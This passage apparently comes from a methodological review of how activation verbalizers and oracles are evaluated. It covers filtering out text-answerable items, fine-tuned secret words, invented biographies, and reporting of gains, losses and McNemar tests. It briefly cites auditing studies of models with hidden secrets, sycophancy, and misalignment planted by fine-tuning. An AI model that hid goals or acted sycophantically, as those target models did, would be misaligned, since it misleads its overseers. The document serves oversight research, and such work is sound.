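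On the MNLI dataset, fine-tuned models changed their predictions in only 47% to 82% of cases. On the reading comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0, they did so in at least 97% of cases, even though models that saw only part of the input also did well. A model given the full input therefore does not necessarily rely on a shortcut in the data. Similarly, a verbalizer may have used its activations on an item that it could have answered without them.

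An unchanged prediction is informative only if the swap changes the correct answer. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out of their study because only 70% of the 50 swapped pairs they inspected were neutral.

Swapping in activations from a random other text is too easy a test for verbalizers, because those activations carry the other text's content, and a verbalizer that only reconstructs the input would change its answer too. The evaluator can instead find two cases in which the tokens are identical but the internal states and the correct answers differ. A solver that reads only those tokens cannot tell the cases apart. If it always gives the same answer, it gets at most one of the two right. If it answers at random and is right on the first case with probability $p$, it is right on the second with probability at most $1 - p$, so it gets both right with probability at most $p(1-p) \le 1/4$.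 This limit holds however capable the solver is, whereas when a held-out solver fails, a better one might still succeed.

Jakkli and colleagues built such a test from 25 pairs of problems. One version of each problem gave all the necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other left some out, for example by giving only the floor area. They collected 54 short segments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions and did not reveal which version it was working on. An oracle received the activations of each segment and had to predict whether the problem was missing information.

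The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems. The rate was similar for incomplete problems, so its overall accuracy must have been about 50%, which is chance. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that it relied mostly on surface cues. Alternatively, the activations of these few neutral words may have contained little about the missing information, in which case the answers could not be read from them. A probe trained on the same activations could help decide between the two explanations.

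In a second test, they took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to backtrack. They edited an earlier step of the reasoning to introduce a different mistake, without changing the tokens that the oracle read. In one problem, the model had verified that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle read the tokens ". Wait," in both versions and updated its explanation correctly, but the phrase "units digit" appeared right before those tokens in the edited text. In the 15 edited cases across several subjects, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before the tokens the oracle read.

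In any test where only a short segment is identical, a verbalizer can pass by recovering the earlier text, which an auditor with the transcript could read. Editing can also invalidate the answer key, since many of the edits made the model stop backtracking or backtrack for an unrelated reason.

AObench's "Not Just Reading Tokens" test works on the same principle. It feeds activations from the same tokens in different contexts to the oracle and checks whether the answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues consider the test relatively clean and report that their training changes improved the score substantially. But it has the same limit, because the earlier text differs between the two contexts. A changed answer also matters only if it fits the new context.

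To rule out recovery of earlier text, the whole text has to stay the same. One way to do this is to alter the activations directly. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the concept "pirate" to a model's activations at various strengths. At a low strength, the model's writing was almost identical to its normal output, and a language model that read it detected no change, but the oracle did. This is encouraging, but they tested only one concept, which they had planted artificially.

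The secret-word models from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, described earlier, provide the clearest result. Each of four base models had three fine-tuned copies, one for each secret word ("moon", "ship" and "snow"). The copies received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The table shows how often the verbalizer's descriptions of the shared text named the copy's own word and how often they named either of the other two.

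| Base model | Own word | Either of the other two words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

For every base model, the verbalizer named a copy's own word more than four times as often as the other two words combined. If it had based its descriptions on the text alone, it would have named each word equally often for all three copies, so the other two words together would have come up about twice as often as the copy's own. The verbalizer also could not have learned to match each copy with its word, as the probes in Bersia and Gaintseva's study might have done, because its training did not include the copies.

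The column for the other words is essential because a verbalizer that mentioned the moon in every description would always name the "moon" copy's word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a fuller version of this control, a grid that shows how often the descriptions of each fine-tuned model mention each word. The control is even more important in that study because a match is counted if any of four sampled descriptions contains the word. At a false-match rate of 2.8% per description, at least one of four independent samples would match falsely about 11% of the time.

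The secret-word items therefore require something beyond the text, but not necessarily activations. The copies' replies contain hints about their words, so an auditor who can prompt the copies might guess the secrets without reading activations. In that case, the secrets would not be privileged information in Li and colleagues' sense.

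## What do verbalizers score once text-answerable items are gone?

In one test of activation oracles, the share of correct, specific answers fell by about half, from 10% to 5%, when researchers removed the cases that a text-only model could answer. In other tests, researchers fine-tune new facts into the target model, so the input text cannot contain the answers and there is little to filter. In one such test, which uses invented biographies, accuracy ranges from zero to 35%.

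### Backtracking before and after filtering

The figures of 10% and 5% come from the backtracking study described earlier, in which an activation oracle had to explain why Qwen3-32B was about to drop a line of reasoning. The researchers collected about 2,300 points where the model backtracked and the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. At each point, they asked the oracle three questions. They used activations from the five tokens before the model backtracked, from "Wait" and the full stop before it, or from both sets of tokens.

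About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. In a separate sample of 77 answers on mixed subjects, a judge model rated about half as vague or generic. The researchers then gave a language model the preceding text without any activations and discarded the cases it answered correctly. This left roughly 100 of the 2,300 turns, which they round to 5%.

The text-only model could therefore match about half of the oracle's successes. However, the 5% is a share of all turns, including those the text-only model answered. The oracle's score on the text-unanswerable turns alone must be higher, by an amount that depends on how many turns the text-only model got right. If the text-only model got 20% right, the oracle would have about 100 successes on the other 1,840 turns, or 5.4%. If it got half right, the oracle's score would be 8.7%.

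Grading errors could also distort such a small share. With one answer per turn, a grader that wrongly accepted 4% of answers would count about 90 false successes. Grading the oracle's answers against the explanations for other turns would show how often the grader accepts a wrong answer.

The correct answers that remain after filtering may also come from nearby text. In the editing test described earlier, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before the tokens the oracle read. An oracle that always named the most recent topic could be right on some turns where a model that read the whole text blamed the wrong step.

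### Longer windows and ranking scores

Bauer and colleagues argue that tests like this one make oracles look weaker than they are. The backtracking study used activations from at most seven tokens, but the reason for a change of approach may be spread over tens of tokens. In their own test, described earlier, lengthening the window from one token to 50 raised average correctness from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5. They also found that oracles hallucinate less when given more activations.

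This is a good objection to the short window, but we can't infer the filtered score from it. A 50-token window also lets the oracle recover 50 tokens of text, and the averages include items that the text-only model explained well. To measure that score, someone would have to repeat the filtering with the longer window and count how many of the additional successes survived.

Bauer and colleagues also think poor calibration largely explains the near-chance sycophancy result reported by Jakkli and colleagues, who ran the backtracking study. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% for every sycophantic response and 10% for every other response. It will always answer "No" and score 50% on a balanced set, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. This is how the original oracle could have an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83 on the sycophancy test described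 earlier.

Calibration cannot explain the earlier result, though, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, which was only 0.60. Their test used ten prompts with a hint about the user's preference and ten without. If each prompt supplied one response, the standard error of that AUC would be about 0.13, so the two results may not conflict.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the same work, counts sycophancy among three tasks where recovering the text cannot help, because the target model's chain of thought never mentions the user. That reasoning holds for a reader who sees only one response. But the paper describes the model as answering A without the hint and B with it. If it did so on every prompt, a text-only solver trained on a few labeled responses could classify the rest by the answer letter.

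### Asking for questions that the text cannot answer

Bauer and colleagues also replaced LatentQA in the oracle's training with the questions described earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote these questions about the second part of a chain of thought, and the oracle receives activations from only the first part. Sonnet was instructed to make the questions hard to answer from the first part's text.

This replacement raised the oracle's score on AObench, their set of evaluations, from 0.244 to 0.310 after adjusting for chance. It was the largest gain from any single change, and all their changes together brought the score to 0.435. But AObench includes tasks that a text reader could also do, such as identifying the subject of a problem, so a higher total does not show that the oracle improved on text-unanswerable items.

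Sonnet may not write such questions even when asked to. It has no access to the activations, so it can only guess what they contain. It has also been given the second part, which makes it hard for it to judge what a reader could predict from the first part alone.

Sonnet may also overlook that a text-only solver can share the target model's weights. The target model wrote the chain of thought, so such a solver could continue the first part several times and answer from its own continuations. A question about whether the model will recheck a division might look unanswerable to Sonnet but be easy for this solver. An evaluator therefore has to test each question on real solvers, giving them the first part's text, and discard the question if they answer it correctly.

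The check matters more for test questions than for training questions. A text-answerable training question rewards the oracle for recovering text, but it does not by itself inflate a reported score.

### Invented biographies

If a target model learned a fact only in fine-tuning and nothing in the input hints at it, a text-only solver has to guess. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA on this principle. They invented 72 people with six attributes each, had language models write 500 biographies and interviews about each person, and fine-tuned target models on these texts. In the test, the target model reads "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the verbalizer has to supply one of that person's attributes.

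The attributes suit the names in the original version but not in the shuffled one. Mohammad Aziz, for example, comes from Pakistan in the first and from France in the second. A third version, called fantasy, uses made-up names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays Zephyrball.

The table gives the share of correct answers with Llama3 as both target and verbalizer. Patchscopes again had one try for each layer of the verbalizer. Two rows show extra checks on the shuffled version.

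| Version and method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | | | | | | |
| Text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| LIT | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| **Shuffled** | | | | | | |
| Text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Text only, as many tries as Patchscopes | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
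| Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| LIT, scored against the original attributes | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| **Fantasy** | | | | | | |
| Text only, Patchscopes and LIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shuffling limits every text-only solver, however capable. If the researchers assign attributes to names at random, the name contains no information about them. A solver that gets $k$ tries cannot expect to score more than

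$$\max_{|G| \le k} \sum_{a \in G} P(a),$$

where $P(a)$ is the share of people with attribute $a$, and $G$ is a set of at most $k$ answers. With one try, the limit is the share of people who have the most common value. If there were 20 equally popular sports, this would be 5%. With 32 tries, however, a solver could name all 20 sports and score 100%.

This probably explains why Patchscopes scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games in the shuffled version. Li and colleagues sampled a text-only Llama3 as many times as Patchscopes had tries, and it scored 19% on both. The remaining gap on board games is about six of the 72 people, and may be due to the chat model's longer answers, which can run past the 20-token limit.

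LIT's answers on the shuffled version mostly fit the names. Li and colleagues found that 94% of its country answers matched the original attributes, while 3% matched the countries the target model was trained on. They conclude that the verbalizer was answering from its own knowledge. But the target model was also pretrained, and it may have kept an association between the name Mohammad Aziz and Pakistan that LIT could have read from the activations. The result therefore does not show which model supplied the country.

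### What the zeros on the fantasy version mean

Li and colleagues checked that the target model had learned the fantasy facts by asking it to complete phrases such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" and counting correct tokens. Accuracy ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music genres, and a model without the fine-tuning scored zero throughout. Yet neither verbalizer recovered any of the facts. A text-only model that read text reconstructed from the activations also scored zero, as expected if the text contains no clues.

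On Ministral, Patchscopes got a very low score on the fantasy version, and Li and colleagues found that the answer counted as correct was part of a longer word in the output.

The verbalizers may have scored zero for reasons other than failing to read available information. The target model can name Veloria when asked where Gravos Brixuna is from, but it may not retrieve the country after reading only "My name is Gravos Brixuna". The fantasy version also requires the verbalizer to spell out words it has never seen, such as "Zephyrball". The shuffled version avoids this second problem because its answers are ordinary words, but a verbalizer can guess them by luck.

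In the larger, 200-person version described earlier, Li and colleagues made the answers more familiar by training the verbalizer on biographies of other people from the same invented world. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT then scored 24% and Patchscopes 35% on people not covered in that training. A linear probe scored 25%, so the activations probably held some information about the attributes, although always naming the most common value would score at least 10%.

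They also tried the reverse, using an ordinary Llama3 as the target and a verbalizer trained on facts about the invented people. The target's activations could not contain these facts, yet LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. The answers must have come from the verbalizer's training or from guessing. Because the verbalizer had been trained on the people in this test, the scores are not directly comparable with the previous ones, but they show that scores of this size are possible when the activations contain nothing about the attributes.

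### Oracles on fine-tuned facts

Karvonen and colleagues claim that activation oracles can recover facts that the target model learned in fine-tuning and that do not appear in the input. One of their tests uses their own shuffled version of PersonaQA, which covers 100 people. They trained the oracle only on the original model's activations, then applied it to a copy fine-tuned on the biographies.

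On three open models, an untrained verbalizer had an accuracy of about 5%, and an oracle trained on all of the training data had about 14%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference for that model.

These scores are low, but they are probably better than guessing. Karvonen and colleagues write that often only three to five of the 100 people share a given value, so always naming one such value would score around 5%. The untrained verbalizer's 5% is an imperfect control, because training may teach an oracle to give shorter answers and to favor popular ones. A better control would score the answers about each person against somebody else's attributes. An oracle that said "pizza" for everyone would score equally well against the right person's attributes and the wrong person's.

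We also don't know how high a score is possible. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but scored near chance when Karvonen and colleagues turned the same facts into yes/no questions. The researchers suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. If so, an oracle could miss most of the answers because the activations did not contain them.

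LIT averaged less than 4% on Li and colleagues' shuffled version. Accuracy on the open models rose as Karvonen and colleagues added training tasks, so the oracles may have done better partly because their training data was larger and more varied. But the target models and the method of inserting activations also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

The secret-word game provides stronger evidence. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each with its own secret word. The oracles received activations from prompts that did not contain the word and named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for interpreting activations. On Secret Side Constraint, where the prompt contains the secret in encoded form, the oracles' lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%.

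The oracle also received the difference between the activations of an original model and a version trained on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Both models read the same prompt, so most of what the activations encode about the text should cancel out. From the oracle's reports, an auditing model identified the right subject, which earned about 2 out of 5. Higher scores required noticing that the trained model was misaligned. An earlier method that needs tuning for each task scored about the same, and black-box approaches scored slightly lower.

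### Analogies that one word does not give away

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test in which the researchers filtered the items with the verbalizer itself. The items are analogies such as "Paris is to France as Baghdad is to Iraq". The researchers took the activations for the first three words and computed

$$h_{\text{France}} + h_{\text{Baghdad}} - h_{\text{Paris}}.$$

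They gave the result to a natural language autoencoder's verbalizer and checked whether its description mentioned Iraq. The full set contains 30,176 analogies about geography, grammar and similar subjects.

A description of Baghdad alone might mention Iraq, which would make the arithmetic unnecessary. The researchers therefore verbalized the third word's activation by itself and kept only the analogies where no description mentioned the target word. The table shows how often descriptions of the combined activation named the target, before and after this filter. The activations came either from the words themselves or from the token that opens the assistant's turn.

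| Model | At the word: all | At the word: filtered | Start of assistant's turn: all | Start of assistant's turn: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 79.4% | 53.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.5% | 78.0% | 73.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.5% | 77.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.7% | 82.0% | 92.9% | 88.5% |

At the words themselves, the filter raises Llama's score slightly and lowers the others by less than ten points, so the verbalizer must usually be combining information from several words. At the start of the assistant's turn, Gemma-3-12B's score falls by almost half, so many of its successes there probably came from an association with the third word.

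This filter would miss some associations. If a description of Baghdad mentioned Iraq 20% of the time, four independent descriptions would all omit it 41% of the time, and the analogy would then stay in the set.

The filtered analogies are still text-answerable, since a person or a language model can read "Paris, France, Baghdad" and answer "Iraq". The filter rules out answering from one word alone, which is enough for studying how the verbalizer combines activations. But high scores on these items can't show whether the verbalizer conveys privileged information.

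### Facts about the author that the target model cannot report

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has picked up from a text but cannot state when asked. They chose a blogger's age, the period a piece of prose dates from, and the native language of someone writing in English. Knowing these things helps a model predict the next word, but training as a chat assistant probably does not teach it to report them.

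One experiment used 901 blog posts, 996 prose excerpts and 849 essays, after documents that stated or directly implied the answer were removed. Qwen3-8B was asked for each attribute with 32 phrasings of the question. It was given either the text or a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's own activations on the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text under almost every phrasing.

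Text inversion cannot easily explain this result, because a verbalizer that reproduced the text perfectly would give Qwen3-8B only what it had in the text-only condition. Testing many phrasings also makes it less likely that the text-only model did worse because of one badly worded question.

However, the verbalizer had training that the text-only model lacked. In the first stage of that training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the text before each position and described the features most useful for predicting the next word. The verbalizer learned to produce similar descriptions from activations, so it may have learned to mention an author's background or the style of a period. The comparison also gave Qwen3-8B 32 to 64 descriptions per document, depending on the attribute. A fairer text-only solver would be a copy of Qwen3-8B trained to write the same kind of descriptions from the text, with the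 same number of samples.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B, so the texts contain clues that the smaller model failed to use when prompted. Bazzani and Mossing recommend choosing new attributes for target models as capable as Opus. For an auditor who has both the text and Opus, the descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations add little information about the author, but they are still useful for finding out what Qwen3-8B represents.

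Bazzani and Mossing also built a test about the target model's behavior. Qwen3-8B wrongly answers a multiple-choice question that includes a misleading hint, and the evaluator asks whether the hint caused the error. The answer key comes from rerunning the question without the hint, so it isn't in the transcript. Scores on this test stopped improving early in the autoencoder's training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little about what a model would have done otherwise, and cite another study in which several activation-based methods, including autoencoders, predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than a reader of the transcript.

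### Filters with trained solvers

None of these studies ran AFLite or a similar filter on a verbalization benchmark. The backtracking study came closest by removing cases individually, but its text-only model had not trained on other turns from the test. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that future evaluations use tasks on which text inversion cannot help and run the oracle without activations as standard checks. Neither check would reveal which answers are common in a particular test set.

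A trained filter would change some benchmarks more than others. On the shuffled biographies, it could learn only which attributes are common. Removing the people with common attributes would lower the score achievable by guessing, but so would starting with a more even mix of attributes.

Filtering would probably remove many more items from the tests about authors. Their texts contain real clues to the answers, and a classifier trained on essays by other writers could learn which mistakes or topics are typical of each native language. Qwen3-8B's poor performance without training is weak evidence of how well such a classifier would do.

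A trained solver might also reduce the 5% that survived in the backtracking study. All of those turns come from arithmetic problems, so a few kinds of mistake may account for many of them. A solver trained on the explanations for other turns could learn to suggest the most common mistake that fits the problem. If the grader accepted those suggestions, some of the roughly 100 remaining successes would count as text-answerable.

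## How are scores reported separately for answerable and unanswerable items?

The oracle's 5% in the backtracking study is a share of all turns, including those the text-only model could explain. Stratified reporting keeps every item but scores the two groups separately, so it would also have given the oracle's score on the turns the text-only model could not explain.

### Easy and Hard test sets

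The method is older than verbalizers. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used it on the premise and hypothesis pairs of SNLI and MultiNLI in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their habits left clues to the correct label. For example, they often contradicted a premise by using a word such as "nobody" or "never".

The researchers trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs and 53.9% of the MultiNLI pairs correctly, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label. The researchers labeled the pairs it got right "Easy" and the rest "Hard", then tested three models that take both sentences as input. The table gives these models' accuracy in percent. The MultiNLI scores are for pairs from the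 same kinds of text as the training data.

| Model | SNLI: all | SNLI: Easy | SNLI: Hard | MultiNLI: all | MultiNLI: Easy | MultiNLI: Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Models score lower on the Hard pairs than on the Easy ones, and Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The separate scores also show progress that the total understates. On MultiNLI, DIIN beats DAM by 2.3 points on the Easy pairs and 8.3 on the Hard ones, so about three quarters of its overall lead comes from the Hard pairs.

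The researchers considered deleting Easy pairs from the data, but warned that this could create new clues and that Easy pairs can test real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. They therefore released the Hard sets for use alongside the original benchmarks.

Hard pairs might be difficult for reasons unrelated to clues in the hypothesis, such as ambiguous wording. *ReClor* (2020), a dataset of 6,138 logical reasoning questions, checks for this by testing people too. *ReClor* trained several models, with different random seeds, on the answer options alone. It used them to label test questions EASY if they could be answered without the passage or the question, and HARD otherwise. Language models did well on the EASY questions and struggled on the HARD ones, while graduate students who read everything did about equally well on both.

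The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) divided its questions using two programs instead of trained classifiers. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 science questions from school tests. One program searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that matched the question and one of the options. The other chose the option whose words appeared near the question's words most often, relative to chance. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

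One Challenge question asks which property of a mineral people can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" appears near "hardness", another option, more often than near "luster". Clark and colleagues separated the Challenge questions from the easy ones because simple methods could answer so many school questions that researchers might mistake progress on easy questions for progress on hard ones.

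### The same total from different items

Suppose a verbalization benchmark has 100 items and a text-only solver gets 64 of them right. Two verbalizers, A and B, also get 64 right each. Verbalizer A solves the same 64 items as the solver, while B solves only 44 of those and 20 that the solver missed.

| | Text-answerable (64 items) | Text-unanswerable (36 items) | All (100 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
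| Verbalizer A | 64 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 64% |
| Verbalizer B | 44 right (69%) | 20 right (56%) | 64% |

The totals are equal, but only verbalizer B solved any items that the solver missed. Verbalizer B also failed on 20 of the 64 items that the solver got right.

When a paper reports only totals, readers can still work out limits on the missing score. Let $v$ be the verbalizer's overall accuracy and $s$ the solver's. Even if the verbalizer got every text-answerable item right, those items would contribute only $s$ to its total, and the rest must come from the text-unanswerable ones. Its accuracy on the text-unanswerable items, $u$, therefore satisfies

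$$\max\left(0, \frac{v-s}{1-s}\right) \le u \le \min\left(1, \frac{v}{1-s}\right).$$

In Li and colleagues' comparison on Llama3, LIT and the text-only model both scored 0.67 on the companies behind products, so LIT could have solved anywhere from none to all of the items that the text-only model missed. On athletes' sports, LIT scored 0.84 and the text-only model 0.76, so LIT must have solved at least about a third of the items that the text-only model missed. Item-by-item results would give the exact shares.

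### Gains and losses

The items that only the verbalizer gets right are its gains over the solver, and the items that only the solver gets right are its losses. Let $G$ and $L$ be the gains and losses as shares of all items, and let $B$ be the share that both get right. The verbalizer's accuracy is $B + G$ and the solver's is $B + L$, so

$$v - s = (B + G) - (B + L) = G - L.$$

For both verbalizers in the example, the difference is zero. Verbalizer A has no gains and no losses, and verbalizer B has 20 of each.

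In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) recommend reporting both numbers. They studied benchmarks in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and identifies the step that caused the failure. They compared these models with simple predictors that cannot check one step against another, much as an evaluator compares a verbalizer with a text-only solver.

A real case on one of these benchmarks resembles verbalizer B. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that looks only at the words of one step at a time each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 of those errors were found by both. GPT-4.1 therefore had 46 gains and 46 losses. It was right on 57% of the errors the classifier missed, higher than its overall accuracy of 50%.

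A high score on the items that a simple predictor misses can also mislead. On 168 logs from an agent that analyzes videos, a rule that always blames the final step was right 123 times. GPT-4.1 found 27 (60%) of the 45 errors that this rule missed, but it missed 39 that the rule found. Overall, it was right only 111 times, which put its accuracy 7.1 percentage points below the rule's.

A model can also score low on the items a simple rule gets wrong and still beat that rule overall. In another benchmark, the model had to name exactly the set of agents at fault in a conversation. The rule "blame everyone" failed on 591 conversations, and GPT-4.1 got only 124 (21%) of those right. But it failed on only nine conversations that the rule got right, so it was 19 points ahead overall.

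How much losses matter depends on how an auditor uses the verbalizer. If the auditor has only the activations, every loss is an item that a reader of the text would have answered correctly. An auditor who has both verbalizer B and the text-only solver, and knows when to use each, could get 84 items right by using B for its 20 gains and the solver for the rest. But on the 40 items where exactly one of the two is right, each is right on 20, so without some other sign of which to trust, the auditor can expect to get no more than 64 right.

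### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues used, asks whether the difference between gains and losses is larger than chance would explain. If the two methods are equally accurate, each item on which they disagree is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{j}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}\right).$$

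A small p-value means that such an uneven split would be unusual if the methods were equally accurate. With 15 gains and 5 losses, for example, $p$ is 0.041. The video logs have 27 gains and 39 losses, which gives a $p$ of about 0.18 if we treat the logs as independent. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether GPT-4.1 is really worse than blaming the final step.

Verbalizer B's 20 gains and 20 losses give a p-value of 1. Verbalizer A never disagrees with the solver, so the test shows no difference for A either.

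The p-value is also a poor measure of the size of the difference. Fifteen gains and five losses give the same p-value on 100 items as on 10,000, but the difference in score is 10 percentage points on 100 items and only 0.1 on 10,000.

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the items are independent. In the benchmark by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, up to five passages share the same question and answer. Fifteen gains and five losses could therefore come from four facts, three of which favored the verbalizer. In that case, counting each fact once would give a p-value of 0.625 instead of 0.041.

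One solution is to resample whole groups of related items, as Xu and Gao do. They draw groups at random, with replacement, until they have as many as the original data contains, and recompute the difference between the two methods. After 10,000 repetitions, they take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. For a verbalization benchmark, each group would contain all the items about one subject.

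### How many gains come from chance?

A text-only model can correctly answer items it missed on an earlier attempt. Xu and Gao asked GPT-4.1 to find the error in each of 285 agent logs, then repeated the test after rewording one step just before the error. Accuracy fell by less than two points, but 15 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Those 10 were 9% of the 111 errors the model had originally missed. When they reworded the step that contained the error, the model found 14% of the errors it had originally missed.

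Items are classed as text-unanswerable because a first text-only attempt got them wrong, so that attempt scores zero on them by selection. A verbalizer's score on these items is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a second text-only attempt on the same items.

Suppose a second run of the solver in the 100-item example gets 56 of the original 64 items right and 8 of the other 36. Verbalizer B's 20 successes on those 36 items should then be compared with 8 rather than zero. Because the second run fails on 8 items that the first got right, some of B's losses may be items the first run got right by luck.

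If a solver gives the same answers every time, the evaluator can reword the question, shuffle any answer options or use a different model. Rewording shows roughly how unstable the solver's answers are. A different model may also know facts that the first one lacks, and so correctly answer text-answerable items that the first model missed. If the second model got 18 of the 36 right, verbalizer B's 20 would be weak evidence that B had conveyed anything beyond the text.

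ARC shows how much a second solver can change the results. The search program scored almost zero on the Challenge Set because its failures had helped define the set. When Clark and colleagues had it search a different collection of text, its score rose to about the level of random guessing, which is roughly 650 of the 2,590 questions, since most have four options. A comparison with the original program would have counted all of these correct answers as gains.

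### More than two groups

Splitting items into only two groups treats an item that the solver nearly always gets right the same as one it got right by luck. An evaluator can instead divide items into bands by a predictability score, such as the held-out score $s(x)$ from the Test-set Stress-Test. The bands might be below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, and above 0.75. The evaluator would then report the accuracy of the verbalizer and of a second text-only solver in each band. If both accuracies decline together from the most predictable band to the least, the verbalizer may only be recovering the text. If the verbalizer stays well ahead of the solver in the lowest band, there is more reason to look for information that the text lacks.

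The bands should use $s(x)$, not the gain from training, $\Delta s(x)$, which is also low for questions that the solver could already answer.

A few wide bands are safer than many narrow ones, because individual scores depend on how the evaluator trains the solver. Brown and colleagues trained the same base model again with a larger adapter (the small set of weights that training changes) and one more pass through the data. The new ranking by $\Delta s(x)$ had a correlation of 0.87 with the old one, but the two shared only 71% of their top 1,000 questions.

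Items can also differ in why the text helps. *GEOPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how vision-language models use images, used Claude Opus 5 to sort 11,372 questions from 14 benchmarks into four categories. Claude was given the question, options and correct answer, but not the image. The table includes the drop in models' accuracy when the researchers replaced the images with blank ones.

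| Category | Role of the text | Questions | Drop with blank images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sufficient | Determines the answer, together with general knowledge | 1,676 | 3.9 |
| Text prior | Suggests the answer, but the image could overturn it | 571 | 19.3 |
| Visual observation | States what to look for in the image | 6,744 | 35.4 |
| Joint evidence | Makes a claim or gives a description to compare with the image | 2,381 | 28.9 |

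The drops fit the categories, since models lose little when the text is sufficient and much more when they need the image. The boundary between the first two categories is less clear. Claude categorized 100 questions twice and put 87 of them in the same category both times. Every disagreement was about whether the text determined the answer or only suggested it. Showing Claude the correct answer may have contributed to these disagreements, because a weak hint can look stronger to someone who already knows the answer.

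An evaluator could adapt the categories by replacing the image with the target model's activations. If the text mentions the United States, it determines the answer "dollar". A blog post may suggest its author's age. Identifying a secret word learned in fine-tuning would require the activations if the text contains no hint of it. A question such as whether the target model believes a claim it has just written would require joint evidence, because the claim is in the text and the belief, if there is one, is in the activations.

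Items whose text only suggests an answer need their own group, because a solver's success on them depends on whether the suggestion happens to be true. Suppose most of the people in a test have the nationality their name suggests, but a few don't. A solver that guesses nationality from names will get the first group right and the second wrong, so the first will be labeled "answerable" and the second "unanswerable." A verbalizer that guesses the same way will then score 100% on the answerable items and 0% on the unanswerable ones. That 0% could look like an inability to read anything, even though the verbalizer got those items wrong because the names were misleading.

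To account for misleading clues, *HypoNLI* (2020) groups sentence pairs by the labels that surface patterns in the hypothesis suggest. A pair is easy if the patterns all point to the correct label and hard if they all point to other labels. Pairs with conflicting patterns or no patterns belong to neither group. Together the two groups contain only 2,087 of SNLI's roughly 10,000 test pairs. The same rule in a verbalization benchmark would separate items with misleading text from items whose text gives no clue.

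Categories based on meaning can miss patterns across a test set. Claude labeled all 700 questions from CV-Bench as visual observation, even though Brown and colleagues found learnable patterns in that benchmark's text, such as the one about books. An evaluator who uses these categories should therefore report a trained solver's score in each category.

### What to report

A reader needs the following information to interpret separate scores:

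- the text-only solver's name, its exact version and the date of the run
- the text it received, including where that text stopped, and whether it trained on other items from the test
- the rule for counting an item as solved, including the number of attempts
- the number of items in each group
- the verbalizer's score on each group, with a confidence interval
- the verbalizer's gains and losses
- the scores of a second text-only run or model on the same groups
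- the verbalizer's score on the full set

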